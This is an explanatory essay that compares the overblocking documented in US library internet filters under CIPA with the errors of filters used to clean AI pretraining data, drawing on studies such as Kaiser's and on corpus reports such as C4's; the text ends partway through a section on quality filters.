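# What library internet filters teach about filtering AI training data

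## What do library internet filters and training-data filters have in common?

A library internet filter is software that stops a library's computers from opening certain web pages. US public libraries began installing them in the late 1990s, mostly to block pornography. A training-data filter is software that removes text from the collection a language model (the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT) learns from. Developers run it before training to keep out junk, abuse, pornography and sometimes dangerous technical knowledge. The two tools serve different people, but the makers of both had to sort far more text than anyone could read. Librarians, courts and researchers spent years documenting what library filters blocked by mistake, and their findings may offer hints about the errors training-data filters make.

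### What the law required

The U.S. *Children's Internet Protection Act* (CIPA) became law in December 2000. Congress had already tried twice to keep sexual material on the internet away from children, with the Communications Decency Act of 1996 and the Child Online Protection Act of 1998. Both regulated online content directly, and neither survived in the courts. *Fencing Out Knowledge* (Batch, 2014), a report for the American Library Association, explained that CIPA instead shifted the job of regulating content to libraries and schools by making filters a condition of certain federal funds. The association had sued to stop the law.

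A library has a duty to filter only if it takes federal library grants or uses the E-Rate program, which gives schools and libraries a discount on internet access. Few can easily do without E-Rate. Sequeira (2026), in *Schools, libraries sound alarm over potential changes to federal internet program*, put it at about $3 billion a year, spread over more than 100,000 schools and 11,000 libraries.

In return, a library must adopt an internet safety policy after a public hearing or meeting, and run a filter on all its computers with internet access, including staff-only computers. The filter must block "visual depictions" that are obscene or that are child pornography. When a minor (someone under 17) is using the computer, it must also block images that are "harmful to minors". The law does not require the filter to block text.

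No one can apply the definition of "harmful to minors" by looking for a word. A sexual image meets the definition only if, taken as a whole, it appeals to a prurient interest, is patently offensive by the standard of what suits minors, and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value for them. A photograph of a naked breast in a guide to breast self-examination is plainly outside the definition, but someone has to consider the photograph's purpose to see that.

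These requirements still stand, but in June the Federal Communications Commission, which enforces them, asked the public whether its current interpretation of some key language is the best one (*Ensuring Children's Safe Use of Screens and E-Rate-Funded Services*, 2026).

### How the products went further

CIPA sets a minimum that libraries are free to exceed, and the commercial filters they bought were designed to block more than that minimum. By 2000, almost 17% of public libraries already ran filters on at least some terminals, and 7% ran them on all terminals, according to the Supreme Court's 2003 opinion in *United States v. American Library Assn., Inc*.

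Much of what outsiders know about how these products work comes from the trial court in the same case. Three federal judges heard 20 witnesses over eight days and ruled against the law. The Supreme Court later reversed them, but their findings of fact remain a detailed account of the technology around 2001. According to *American Library Association, Inc. v. United States* (Becker, 2002), each company kept a list of web addresses, with between 200,000 and 600,000 at the three companies whose representatives testified. Each address had one or more topic labels, and the librarian chose which topics to block. When a patron requested a page, the software looked up the address and, if it had a blocked label, showed a notice that the page was blocked.

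The four leading products each offered 30 to 40 topics. "Pornography" was one, but a library could also block "Swimsuits", "Tasteless/Gross", "Abortion Advocacy" or "Sex Education", depending on the brand. None of the topics matched the legal definitions in CIPA. In *Internet Filters*, a report highly critical of the technology, Heins, Cho and Feldman (2006) wrote that even the narrowest topics, such as "adult", caught text as well as pictures, including much that no court would be likely to find obscene or harmful to minors.

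Compiling the lists was harder than using them. The companies typed keywords into search engines, followed links from the results, and then sorted what they had found with keyword searches and statistical programs. These automated methods relied on text, so they could miss a page of explicit photographs with no words on it, even though the law was about photographs.

People then checked many of the results, and one company reported that a human reviewer made every final decision. But each company had only between eight and a few dozen reviewers, while the web grew by about 1.5 million pages a day. To keep up, three dozen reviewers would each have had to read more than 40,000 new pages a day. So the companies took shortcuts, most commonly labeling a whole site at once. The filtering company N2H2 put every page of Salon, a news and cultural commentary magazine, under "Sex, Profanity" because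 the site ran a regular column about sex.

### What developers filter, and why

Developers first train a language model on an enormous body of text, the pretraining corpus, to predict each next word (strictly, each next fragment of a word) from the ones before. During this stage, called pretraining, the model learns grammar, facts, styles of writing and many attitudes. A later and much smaller stage, post-training, turns the model into an assistant and teaches it what to refuse.

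Most training text comes from the web, and recent large models are trained on trillions of words. Someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours every day would need about 23,000 years to read one trillion. Developers can look at samples, but software has to make nearly all the decisions about individual pages.

Early developers could avoid unwanted text by choosing their sources carefully. *What Are They Filtering Out* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025), which surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and their data, notes that Google's BERT learned from Wikipedia and a collection of books with no filter. The open web offers far more text than such sources, but the quality is much worse. A lot of it is spam, navigation menus and boilerplate, which waste computing time and teach the model to write badly. Some is insulting or hateful text that a model can learn to reproduce, and some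 is pornography, a little of which is illegal to possess. More recently, some developers have also removed technical material that could help someone build a weapon, in the hope that a model cannot reveal what it never learned.

Developers filter training data with lists of forbidden words and web addresses, and with classifiers, which are programs that learn from labelled examples to tell one sort of text from another.

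### Overblocking, underblocking and the threshold

Suppose a library's patrons request 1,000 different web pages in a week, and 100 are pornographic. The library's filter scores each page between 0 and 1 by how closely its words resemble those on known pornographic pages, and blocks every page that scores above 0.8.

One of the 1,000 pages is a hospital leaflet on breast cancer. It repeats the words "breast" and "nipple" and describes where to touch and what to feel for, so the filter scores it 0.85 and blocks it. This is overblocking, or a false positive, because the page should get through under the filter's stated purpose. Another page consists of explicit photographs with a few bland captions. The filter scores it 0.3 and lets it through, which is underblocking, or a false negative.

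Precision and recall measure how often a filter blocks material it shouldn't and how often it misses material it should block. For example, a filter meant to block pornography might block 90 of 100 pornographic pages, along with 30 other pages. Its precision is the share of blocked pages that are pornographic, 90 out of 120, or 75%. Its recall is the share of pornographic pages that it blocked, 90 out of 100, or 90%.

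The cut-off score of 0.8 is the threshold. If the librarian lowers it to 0.5, the filter catches nearly all the pornography and a great many other pages besides:

| Threshold | Pages blocked | Pornographic pages among them | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 120 | 90 | 75% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 250 | 98 | 39% | 98% |

Raising the threshold to 0.9 would let the leaflet through, but it would also let more pornography through. A better classifier can improve both precision and recall, but changing the threshold on any given classifier mostly trades one error for the other. Word lists have the same trade-off, although they don't use a score. In Becker's illustration, a filter that blocks every page containing "sex" will underblock much less, and overblock much more, than one that blocks only pages containing the phrase "free pictures of people having sex". Library products also came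 with stricter and looser settings. Women's eNews' *Internet Filters Screen Out Health Information* (2002) reported a study in which the share of health sites wrongly blocked rose from 1.4% at the loosest setting to 24% at the strictest.

At the threshold of 0.8, the example filter wrongly blocks 30 pages, which is 25% of everything it blocks but only about 3% of the 900 harmless pages. Both percentages are called the "overblocking rate". The trial court counted errors as a share of blocked pages, while the health study counted them as a share of harmless pages, so their rates aren't directly comparable. For training data, the share of harmless pages wrongly blocked is often more useful because the collections are so large. A filter that wrongly removes 1% of a billion harmless pages discards ten million.

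Whether a block counts as overblocking also depends on the filter's purpose. If a library chooses to block "Sex Education" and the software blocks a page on contraception, the software has worked as described, even though CIPA doesn't require that block. Any fault lies in the choice of topic. Overblocking is harder to identify in training data because developers' stated purposes can be very loose. Google's report on its Gemma models, which Stranisci and Hardmeier quote, gives the aim as removing "harmful or low-quality content". It is difficult to show that a removal was a mistake by that standard.

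### The comparison as a claim to test

Training-data filters make the same kinds of mistakes as library filters, on the same subjects and for the same reason.

The supposed reason is that both are context-blind, meaning that they judge text by its words or other surface features, without regard to who is speaking, to whom or for what purpose. The statistical programs that Becker described in 2002 started from documents that someone had already sorted into groups, learned how much weight to give each word or other feature, and then assigned new documents to a group with a certain probability. A toxicity classifier for training data works the same way. A modern classifier can take in more of a sentence than a keyword search can, so it may make fewer mistakes. But library filter companies had people check much of what they listed, while hardly anyone checks what a training-data filter removes.

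The workings of both kinds of filter are also hidden from the people they affect. Filtering companies treated their lists as trade secrets, and N2H2's lawyer got permission to intervene in the CIPA trial and object to testimony that might reveal them. The companies generally did not tell site owners that their sites were blocked. Batch wrote that the filters were "black boxes" for libraries. A patron who hit a block did see a screen that said so, but someone who asks a language model about breast cancer gets an answer with no sign of which pages were left out of the training data.

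Developers have become less open about this over time. Stranisci and Hardmeier list ten models, including GPT-4 and Claude, whose technical reports mention no strategy for filtering harmful content. C4, a web corpus that Google built for an earlier model, is an exception because anyone can compare its filtered and unfiltered versions. Research on what filters remove therefore relies heavily on open corpora like C4, and it is uncertain how well the findings describe the filters used inside the largest companies.

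The two kinds of filter may also make errors on the same subjects, though this is the least certain similarity. The witnesses at the CIPA trial included a man who had used the internet to research breast cancer and reconstructive surgery for his mother, and a young woman who, as a teenager, had found information about her own sexuality only through a library's internet connection. Filters may wrongly block pages like the ones they needed because medicine, sex education and pornography use many of the same words. The same overlap exists in a pretraining corpus. Training-data filters might also wrongly remove text that shares words with hate speech, since people targeted by a slur sometimes use it among themselves, and old newspapers print words that a toxicity classifier would score as hate. These overlaps are only a reason to suspect errors. A filter with a well-chosen threshold might keep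 nearly all of this text, and the only way to find out is to measure what it removes.

The obvious difference between the two tools is where they operate. A library filter blocks a reader's access to a page that still exists. The reader can ask a librarian to unblock it, or can open it at home if they have a connection there (in 2014 Batch counted 60 million Americans with neither home broadband nor a smartphone). A mistaken block affects a person who wanted that page on that day.

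A training-data filter determines what a model learns. When it removes a page, no reader is waiting for that page, and nobody can unblock it for a model that has finished training. Yet the loss may not matter, since thousands of other pages repeat most of the information in, for example, a breast cancer leaflet. An error rate that would be a serious failure in a library could be harmless in training if the errors are scattered. If they cluster on one subject, or on one group's way of writing, the remaining data may be too thin or too one-sided for the model to learn from.

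## What did studies of library filters find?

Library filters wrongly blocked a small share of harmless pages overall, and a much larger share of pages about condoms, safe sex and homosexuality. The share blocked depended mostly on which settings the library chose. Researchers never agreed on an overall error rate, partly because they picked their test pages in very different ways.

### The Kaiser study of health information

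The 1.4% and 24% figures in the previous section come from one of the most careful tests, which the Kaiser Family Foundation, a health charity, paid for. Richardson, Resnick and colleagues published it in December 2002 as *Does Pornography-Blocking Software Block Access to Health Information on the Internet?* To imitate a teenager looking things up, they used six popular search engines with no filter running. They searched for 24 health topics, including breast cancer, herpes, abortion and homosexuality, and ran another six searches for pornography.

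The researchers then classed 2,467 of the 3,987 results as health information, 516 as pornography and the other 1,004 as neither. They added 586 leading health sites for teenagers, which brought the health total to 3,053. Finally, they checked which sites each of seven filters blocked. Six were common in schools and libraries (CyberPatrol, 8e6, SmartFilter, Websense, Symantec and N2H2), and the seventh was for home computers.

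*See No Evil*, the Communication Initiative's summary of the foundation's longer report, describes the three settings the researchers defined. The least restrictive setting blocked only pornography. The intermediate setting, modeled on one statewide school network, also blocked topics such as nudity, drugs and hate. The most restrictive setting covered anything a school or library might plausibly want to block, including tobacco, swimsuits and dating.

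| Setting | Pornographic sites blocked | Health sites blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Least restrictive | 87% | 1.4% |
| Intermediate | 90% | 5% |
| Most restrictive | 91% | 24% |

In the researchers' collection, going from the least to the most restrictive setting would block roughly 20 more pornographic sites and 690 more health sites. Most of the loss comes from the last step, between intermediate and most restrictive, which stops about five more pornographic sites and about 580 more health sites. (The exact ratio depends on how many sites of each kind the researchers collected, but the percentages are lopsided enough by themselves.)

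This happened because a stricter setting blocked more subjects, rather than lowering the threshold for pornography as in the earlier example of the breast cancer leaflet. Blocking swimsuits and tobacco catches very little of the pornography that a filter has missed, and each new subject adds its own list of sites and its own mistakes.

The filters blocked sexual health sites much more often than health sites in general. According to Associated Press' *Net Filters Can Block Health Sites*, they blocked 9% of sexual health sites at the least restrictive setting and 50% at the most restrictive. At the intermediate setting, they blocked 27% of sites about condoms and 20% of sites about safe sex. They blocked fewer results for "birth control" and "herpes", which are also sexual topics. PBS NewsHour's *Internet Filters Can Block Health Information, Study Says* (2002) reported that "gay" was also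 among the worst-affected search terms. Even at the least restrictive setting, the filters blocked about one in ten harmless results for it.

Some of the blocked pages came from the US government. Some filters, at their most restrictive settings, blocked a Centers for Disease Control and Prevention page of facts about genital herpes and a Food and Drug Administration guide to birth control. Symantec's filter blocked a National Institutes of Health fact sheet on herpes even at the least restrictive setting.

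The choice of product made little difference to the average blocking rate. At the least restrictive setting, the filters blocked between 0.6% and 2.3% of health sites. But they often blocked different sites. At that setting, 33% of safe-sex sites were blocked by at least one product, and at the most restrictive setting 91% were.

Both sides of the argument over filters found support in these results. David Burt, a spokesman for the filter maker N2H2, told Women's eNews that filters only "block a little of what they're not supposed to block". He admitted that the company's filters had once blocked important information on breast cancer, but said it had fixed the problem. The director of the American Library Association's Washington office saw political bias in what the filters blocked. KFF's own summary, *See No Evil* (2002), concluded that filters can block pornography without much harm to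 health searches unless they are set to their most restrictive levels.

Whether Burt's reassurance applied to real libraries depends on the settings they used. The foundation also surveyed 20 school districts and library systems that ran filters, and only one used the least restrictive setting, according to California Healthline's *Internet Filters Often Block Sexual Health Information, Study Finds*. The survey was tiny, but it suggests that most students and patrons faced a higher block rate than the 1.4% the products could achieve.

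### Why the trial court had no single error rate

The judges in the CIPA trial had ruled about six months earlier, without the Kaiser study. They had four other attempts to measure error rates, three from the government and one from the law's opponents, and found flaws in all of them. Becker wrote their opinion, which also circulates under the title *Children's Internet Protection Act (CIPA) Ruling* (US District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, 2002).

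The main difficulty was deciding which pages to test. Two of the experts built their lists from keyword searches. The judges gave those studies little weight because such a list is neither a random sample of the web nor representative of what library patrons look at.

The other two studies used records of what patrons had tried to open. Cory Finnell, a consultant working for the government, reviewed every site that filters had blocked at three public libraries over periods from three days to a month. He counted a block as correct if the site fitted the filtering company's own description of the category. By that standard, about 6% of the blocked sites were wrongly blocked in Tacoma, Washington, 15% in Westerville, Ohio, and 5% in Greenville, South Carolina.

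Geoffrey Nunberg, an expert on automated classification who testified for the law's opponents, got very different results from the same records. Heins and colleagues explain that Finnell had counted each blocked site once, even if patrons had tried to open many pages on it. When Nunberg allowed for the separate pages, the error rates in Tacoma and Westerville exceeded 50%. He also thought Finnell had accepted some plainly harmless sites as correct blocks, including *The Journal of Contemporary Obituaries*, and put Greenville's error rate at 20% or more.

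In a separate study, Tacoma's head librarian, David Biek, took a random sample of 786 blocks at the library from October 2000, ten months before the period that Finnell examined. He found that 2% were mistakes by the filtering company's definitions and 4% by the library's own policy. So the error rate of one product in one library was 2%, 4%, 6% or more than 50%, depending on who counted and what they counted as a mistake.

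The judges treated Finnell's figures as minimums. Patrons knew the filters were running, so they may have avoided borderline sites that the software would have blocked by mistake. Neither Finnell nor Biek had kept copies of the pages, so nobody could check their decisions. Both had also mostly used standards much broader than the law's, which meant a page of ordinary nudity could count as a correct block even though CIPA doesn't require a library to keep it from adults.

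The law's opponents also looked for mistakes directly. Benjamin Edelman, a systems administrator at Harvard, ran more than 500,000 web addresses through four leading filters set to block only sexual material. He took most of the addresses from parts of Yahoo's directory that had nothing to do with sex, such as "Government", and from lists of similar sites. He found 6,777 addresses that at least one filter blocked. Joseph Janes, a professor of information science, then had a team review a random sample of 699 of the blocked sites. The team judged 68% of the sample suitable for a library to recommend.

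After Edelman published the list, the maker of Cyber Patrol effectively conceded the point by unblocking 93% of the listed sites that its product had blocked.

Edelman's total is only about 1.4% of the addresses he tested, and three of the four filters blocked less than 0.5% each. The judges still concluded that each product wrongly blocked at least tens of thousands of pages. Such low rates can produce that many errors because the web then had around two billion pages that search engines could in principle find.

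The filters made odd mistakes. All four blocked a site about bad breath. Cyber Patrol classed a Christian orphanage in Honduras as "Adult/Sexually Explicit", and N2H2 classed a fly-fishing company in Alberta as "Pornography". The US District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania found no neat pattern in these errors and often could not tell why they had happened. One possible cause is that many unrelated sites can share a numeric internet address, so a company that blocks the address to stop one site also blocks the others. A harmless site can also be blocked because it now has the address of a pornographic site that has closed.

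The errors Edelman found look scattered and those the Kaiser researchers found look clustered, but the two studies are compatible because library filters made both kinds of error. Edelman deliberately tested pages far from the subject of sex, where only stray errors could turn up. The Kaiser researchers included the subjects where filters were most likely to make mistakes.

The filters also disagreed in Edelman's test, as they did in Kaiser's. Of the 6,777 blocked sites, 5,390 were blocked by only one filter and 398 by all four. Patrons of a library with one filter lose only what that filter blocks, but a collection of text that goes through several filters in turn loses everything that any of them rejects.

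### The survey of filter tests

Most of the famous examples of overblocking come from smaller tests. Heins and colleagues gathered nearly 100 tests, ranging from anecdotes about a few blocked sites to large experiments. They did this first for the National Coalition Against Censorship in 2001 and later for the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute. Both organizations oppose mandatory filtering.

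The anecdotes show clearly how a filter went wrong. CYBERsitter, a filter for home computers, blocked a news item on Amnesty International's site because it contained the words "least 21". The item reported that "at least 21" people had been killed or wounded in Indonesia and East Timor, but the filter presumably treated the phrase as an age limit on a pornographic site. SurfWatch blocked the Archie R. Dykes Medical Library at the University of Kansas because of the name "Dykes". Several products blocked the official site of Dick Armey, then a leader of the House of Representatives.

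Blocking less text was not always safer. CYBERsitter could remove a single word and leave the rest of the page. In one notorious case, it removed "homosexual" from a sentence saying that the Catholic Church opposes homosexual marriage, leaving readers with the false claim that the Church opposes marriage.

These cases cannot show how often filters made mistakes, because many of the testers chose pages they expected to cause trouble. In 1997 a team of librarians led by Karen Schneider included questions such as "How do beavers make their dams?" because they might trip up a keyword filter. In 2001 *Consumer Reports* found that America Online's "Young Teen" setting blocked 63% of a set of legitimate sites. But the set had only 53 sites, which the magazine had chosen because they dealt with controversial subjects, so the result is very little help in judging how the filter treated ordinary sites.

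Some testers were also campaigners, including Bennett Haselton, who ran Peacefire, a group that published many reports of wrongly blocked sites. Haselton (2002) acknowledged in *A Critique of Filtering* being biased against filtering in general. In one test, Haselton tried to avoid hand-picking sites by running 1,000 ".com" addresses through America Online's "Mature Teen" setting. The filter blocked five, one of which sold vinegar and seasonings. That is an error rate of 20% among blocked sites, but Haselton warned that with so few blocks the true rate could be anywhere from 5% to 75%.

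Resnick and two of his colleagues from the Kaiser study argued in 2004 that testers should stop picking sites that interest them. They recommended a process that someone else could repeat, such as collecting every site a group of users visits, with enough sites on each subject to measure it separately. Heins and colleagues agreed that this was an improvement but distrusted error rates altogether. They argued that pages are not interchangeable, because the blocked page may be the one a reader needed. They thought long lists of blocked sites were more useful.

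That seems right from a reader's or publisher's point of view. For training data, the rates are more informative, and the anecdotes are mainly useful as clues to the causes.

At least one of the larger tests in the survey supports Kaiser's finding about where the errors fall. In 2001 Sylvie Brunessaux and colleagues tested ten filters for the European Commission on 4,449 addresses in five languages. On average the filters blocked 9% of the harmless sites, but 19% of sites about sex education and 22% of sites about gay and lesbian issues. They blocked only 52% of the pornography overall, and 67% of the pornography in English. However, the researchers used the strictest settings, at which some products deliberately block sex education.

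### "Don't Filter Me"

A filter can block harmless pages even if it never confuses one word with another. In February 2011, the American Civil Liberties Union started its "Don't Filter Me" campaign after hearing from students about filters in their schools. Oltmann recounts in *Accessing LGBTQ+ Content in One US State* that the students had found they could open sites that condemned homosexuality but not sites that supported LGBTQ+ people. Schools commonly blocked the site of the Trevor Project, which works to prevent suicide among young LGBTQ+ people, even though the site contained nothing sexually explicit.

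This happened because of how the filter categorized sites. The school district of Camdenton, Missouri, used URL Blacklist, which filed sites supportive of gay rights under "sexuality" and hostile ones under "religion". A school that blocked "sexuality" to keep out pornography therefore also blocked one side of a public debate while leaving the other open. Keyword matching is a poor explanation, since supporters and opponents of gay rights use many of the same words.

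Most schools changed their settings when the ACLU contacted them, and some filtering companies changed their categories. Camdenton refused, and the ACLU sued. In February 2012 a federal judge ordered the district to stop using the product as it stood. The district settled the next month.

These blocks followed URL Blacklist's own rules, so Finnell would have counted them as correct if he had tested the product by his usual method.

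In a 2017 study of filters in Alabama's schools and public libraries, Peterson, Oltmann and Knox found that no two institutions had configured the same product in the same way. Several libraries had chosen to block LGBTQ+ content, some by switching on a category called "alternative lifestyle".

### A later study that found little blocking

In 2022 Oltmann tested public libraries in a politically conservative Southern state and found almost no sign of the problem. A volunteer built a test list of 100 addresses. Ninety came from searching for "LGBTQ" together with each of nine subjects, such as religion, psychology, relationships and sex, and taking the first ten different sites each time. The other ten came from a search for "pro-family", a phrase opponents of gay rights often use.

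Oltmann drove to 13 libraries that had agreed to take part and tried to open every address on a public computer. Libraries with strict filters might have declined to participate, so Oltmann then visited another 13 without telling them, in counties where Donald Trump had won a similar share of the 2020 vote. Across all 26 libraries, an average of 95% of the sites opened. The results were much the same regardless of the community's size, how conservative it was, or whether the library had volunteered. The filters were no more likely to block LGBTQ+ organizations than news sites. At least one site, a "pro-family" one hosted in Singapore, failed to open because Singapore blocked access, not because of the library's filter.

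Few of the 11 staff members Oltmann interviewed could say in any detail what their filter blocked, and some were surprised that it allowed the sites. One librarian, whom Oltmann calls Mary, had expected the filter to block them because the local community was not especially welcoming. Another, called Brennan, had often heard at conferences that filters block breast cancer research, but could not remember any patron complaining about that. A colleague elsewhere pointed out that patrons don't always ask for help.

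Many of the addresses in the study belonged to large, well-known sites, such as CNN, the BBC and Wikipedia, which a filter is unlikely to block. The study also did not measure how much pornography the filters stopped, so a library that had switched its filter off would have scored close to 100%. Still, unlike most earlier tests, Oltmann's study visited real libraries and used a list that was not designed to expose filters' mistakes.

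### What changed between 2002 and 2022?

Filtering may have changed less than the headlines suggest. In the Kaiser study, filters at their least restrictive setting let through about 90% of the harmless results for "gay". Twenty years later, Oltmann found that 95% of LGBTQ+ sites got through. The two studies used different lists of sites, so the five-point gap could easily be noise.

The contrast is much larger between Oltmann's libraries and Kaiser's intermediate setting, which blocked 20% to 27% of the harmless results for "condoms", "safe sex" and "gay". If libraries in 2002 mostly used settings like that, and libraries in 2022 mostly blocked only pornography, the change in settings would explain most of the improvement. There is some evidence that libraries had moved in this direction by 2005, when most library systems in Rhode Island blocked only "sex", "adult content" and "nudity".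 But this explanation is a guess, because Oltmann did not report which categories the 26 libraries had switched on.

The products probably improved as well. Companies corrected errors when someone published a list of them, as Cyber Patrol's maker did in 2001 and others did after "Don't Filter Me". Measuring the improvement would require running an old and a new version of the same product on the same pages, which no one seems to have done.

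A filter's measured accuracy also depends on how the test sites are chosen. The first results from a search engine are mostly popular sites, which filters tend to handle better. For pornography, Edelman found that the four filters blocked 86% of the first hundred results for "free adult sex", but only 79% of the results near the 800th. If the same is true of harmless sites, Oltmann's list was an easy test, and so, to some extent, was Kaiser's, since it also came from search engines.

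Of these three explanations, settings have the best evidence. In the Kaiser study, the share of health sites blocked depended far more on the filter's setting than on the product. Settings also explain why schools still have the problem. In 2022, the ACLU complained that a Texas school district was blocking the Trevor Project's website, and the district unblocked the site in its high schools by changing the settings.

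### Three causes of overblocking

The overblocking in these studies had three different causes: crude matching, strict settings, and categories wider than the law.

Crude matching puts a page in a category where it doesn't belong, even by the filtering company's own definition. The Dykes medical library and the Honduran orphanage are examples, although only the library's case involved a misleading word. Finnell's error rates measure only this cause, because Finnell used the companies' definitions. Better software can reduce crude matching, and the company can correct individual errors once it knows about them.

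Strict settings block pages that a filter has sorted correctly but that the library had no need to block. A library that only wants to stop pornography but also switches on "drugs" may lose pages about addiction. The librarian can fix this at no cost by switching the category off, whereas better software wouldn't help. But someone has to know which categories are on, and most of the people Oltmann interviewed didn't know.

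Even a library with careful settings and perfectly accurate software would have overblocked, because the companies' categories were broader than the law, which covers only certain images. Websense's "Adult" category included "light adult humor and literature". N2H2 had a "Sex" category specifically for depictions of sexual activity that were not meant to arouse. N2H2 let libraries make exceptions for medical and educational sites, but in November 2001 it had marked only 2.9% of its "Sex" sites as medical and 3.6% as educational. Librarians could unblock individual pages, but only the company could redraw a category. Developers who filter their own training data have more control, because they can change the category, the setting and the software themselves.

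## Why do filters that ignore context remove harmless text?

The words and other features that mark a page as harmful also appear on harmless pages, which are far more common. A filter can therefore classify most pages correctly and still remove more harmless text than harmful text. The amount and kind of text it removes depend on how it works.

### Eight ways to keep harmful text out

Stranisci and Hardmeier sorted the methods in their 55 technical reports into eight families. Some models appear in more than one.

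| Family | What the developers do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritative sources | Take text only from trusted collections | BERT |
| Document seeding | Take pages that some signal recommends, such as Reddit votes | GPT-3 |
| Quality-based | Keep pages that resemble a trusted reference | GPT-3, Gopher |
| Toxicity classifier | Remove text that a trained model scores as abusive | Qwen, OLMo |
| Rule-based | Remove text that contains listed words or breaks other fixed rules | T5, Falcon |
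| Address blocklist | Remove everything from listed websites | Falcon |
| Human-in-the-loop | Have people choose sites or judge text | BLOOM, LaMDA |
| Safety policy | Apply the company's own policy | Gemini, Llama 3 |

The "safety policy" label covers very different practices. Gemini's report says that the team removed harmful content in line with its policies, and little more. The Llama 3 team detected toxic text but left it in, and at a later stage used what it had learned.

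According to the survey, developers once filtered harmful text and published enough for outsiders to examine the results, but they later disclosed less. Most of the recent reports in the survey follow standard documentation templates but fill them with generic descriptions, and few developers release the code. Stranisci and Hardmeier think interest moved to making models safe in post-training instead. The newest models they surveyed date from 2024, so the survey can't show whether this has changed since.

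Four of the families use software to judge individual pages: rules, address blocklists, toxicity classifiers and quality filters. Language identification does too, but the survey excludes it because it isn't meant to reduce harm.

### Word lists and long documents

The best-documented word list is the one Google used for C4, the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". According to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), someone first compiled it to stop a search engine from suggesting rude words as people typed. A mistake there does little harm, because the user can still finish typing the word. Google used the same list, which includes "sex", to discard every page that contained at least one entry.

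This rule is especially hard on long documents, because each extra word is another chance of a match. Suppose a listed word turns up by chance once in every 100,000 words of harmless text. (This figure is invented for illustration.) A document of *n* words then has a probability of 1 − 0.99999ⁿ of containing at least one:

| Document | Chance of removal |
|---|---|
| 500-word page | 0.5% |
| 5,000-word article | 4.9% |
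| 50,000-word book | 39% |

In a corpus of a million of these pages and a thousand of these books, the filter would remove about 0.5% of the documents but 4% of the text. Words are less evenly scattered in real text. A novel that contains one swear word probably contains several, so fewer books would contain any than calculated. But a longer document still has more chances to match.

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* compares C4 with a version made without the word list. That version has 395 million documents and 198 billion tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads), while C4 has 365 million documents and 156 billion tokens. So the list removed about 8% of the documents and 21% of the text. By these figures, the removed documents averaged about 1,400 tokens and the remaining ones about 430.

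Chance matches probably explain some of that difference, but erotic stories may also be longer than the average web page. The totals don't measure how much of the removed text was harmless, which depends on what the text was about. The word list was also a small part of C4's cleaning. Other rules, such as a ban on pages with fewer than five sentences, had already cut 1.1 billion English pages to 395 million.

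Developers can avoid the length problem by measuring what share of a page's words are on the list. *From Data to Device* (Gold, Schwirjow and colleagues, 2026) describes ELMOD, a German and English model whose developers removed a page only if more than 0.5% of its words were on the list. That is one word in 200, so a 50,000-word book would need more than 250 matches. A single match could still remove a page of under 200 words. The filter could also remove a longer page whose subject is on the list, such as advice on safe sex that often uses the word "sex".

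### Address lists

An address blocklist removes pages without looking at their text, so it can block a whole site because of one column, as N2H2 did with Salon.

Gold and colleagues used a list called UT1, which Toulouse Capitole University publishes and which groups websites into categories, much as the library products did. *FLUX* (Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of filtering steps, also named FLUX, that uses the same list and rejects every site in any of its categories. A library would get a similar effect by blocking every topic its filter offered.

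FLUX then looks for banned words within the address. Some words count only if hyphens or full stops separate them from the rest of the address. Others count anywhere, even inside a longer word. If "sex" were one of these, the filter would reject any address containing "Essex". FLUX rejects an address containing words from a third, less suspicious group only if it contains two of them.

Address filters usually remove a small share of the text. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that checking addresses for banned words removed 0.9% of the pages for Dolma 3, the corpus behind the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 models. But the developers had started with 252.6 billion pages, so the filter removed 2.3 billion, more than all the pages search engines could find when the CIPA judges ruled.

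### How a classifier learns the wrong lesson

Unlike a word list, a toxicity classifier weighs all the words on a page, so one stray match won't necessarily get the page removed. But the classifier can also learn errors from its labelled examples.

For the original Dolma corpus, developers trained a classifier on the Jigsaw dataset, a collection of online comments that people had marked as toxic or not. Those labels are the training program's only information about toxicity, and mistakes can enter in two ways.

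The labels used to train a filter may be wrong, because someone who reads a comment on its own often can't tell who wrote it or to whom. If they mark a friendly, in-group use of a slur as abuse, the filter learns to do the same. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which hate-speech classifiers reproduced their annotators' stereotypes.

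The labels may also be right but attached to an unusual set of examples. Imagine a training set with 1,000 comments containing the word "gay", of which 600 are insults, because the comments came from places where people insult each other. Every label is correct, and the classifier correctly learns that in this set the word usually accompanies abuse. On the wider web, the word might be part of an insult on only one page in 100. The classifier would then be suspicious of the other 99 for no good reason. (These figures are also invented.)

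Standard tests can miss both problems. Developers usually hold back some of the labelled examples from training and check whether the classifier agrees with their labels. If the same people labelled both sets, repeating their mistakes counts as correct. If both sets came from the same sources, developers learn little about how the classifier will do on text from other sources.

Stranisci and colleagues found that the Dolma classifier wrongly flagged a sentence about scraping rough skin off a wart to see the tiny blood clots inside. The word list from C4 let the same sentence through, so the classifier makes at least one mistake that the list doesn't.

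Two classifiers can disagree just as much. When Stranisci and Hardmeier compared profanity-check with the Dolma classifier, profanity-check flagged only 36% of the text that the Dolma classifier flagged.

To compare filters with human judgment, Stranisci and colleagues asked two linguistics students whether they would remove each of 500 sentences. The students would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that word lists or toxicity classifiers had flagged. The researchers deliberately picked many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, so this figure is not the filters' error rate on the web. The students also had to weigh the harm of keeping a sentence against the harm of removing it, and they agreed with each other only moderately. Still, the result suggests that, in hard cases, the filters remove a lot of text that a person would keep.

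More capable classifiers read whole sentences, and some developers try to train them to distinguish discussing a harmful subject from promoting it. *Towards Safer Pretraining*, for example, sorts pages into "topical" and "toxic" according to their intent. This should prevent the removal of pages like the one on warts. But someone still has to label the intent of the training examples, and the quality of those labels limits the classifier's accuracy.

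### Quality filters and language identification

Developers can build a quality filter without examples of harmful text. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, by Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, describes the usual method. Developers choose a small set of text they consider good and train a classifier to distinguish it from ordinary web pages. They then score every page in the corpus and keep only the highest-scoring pages.

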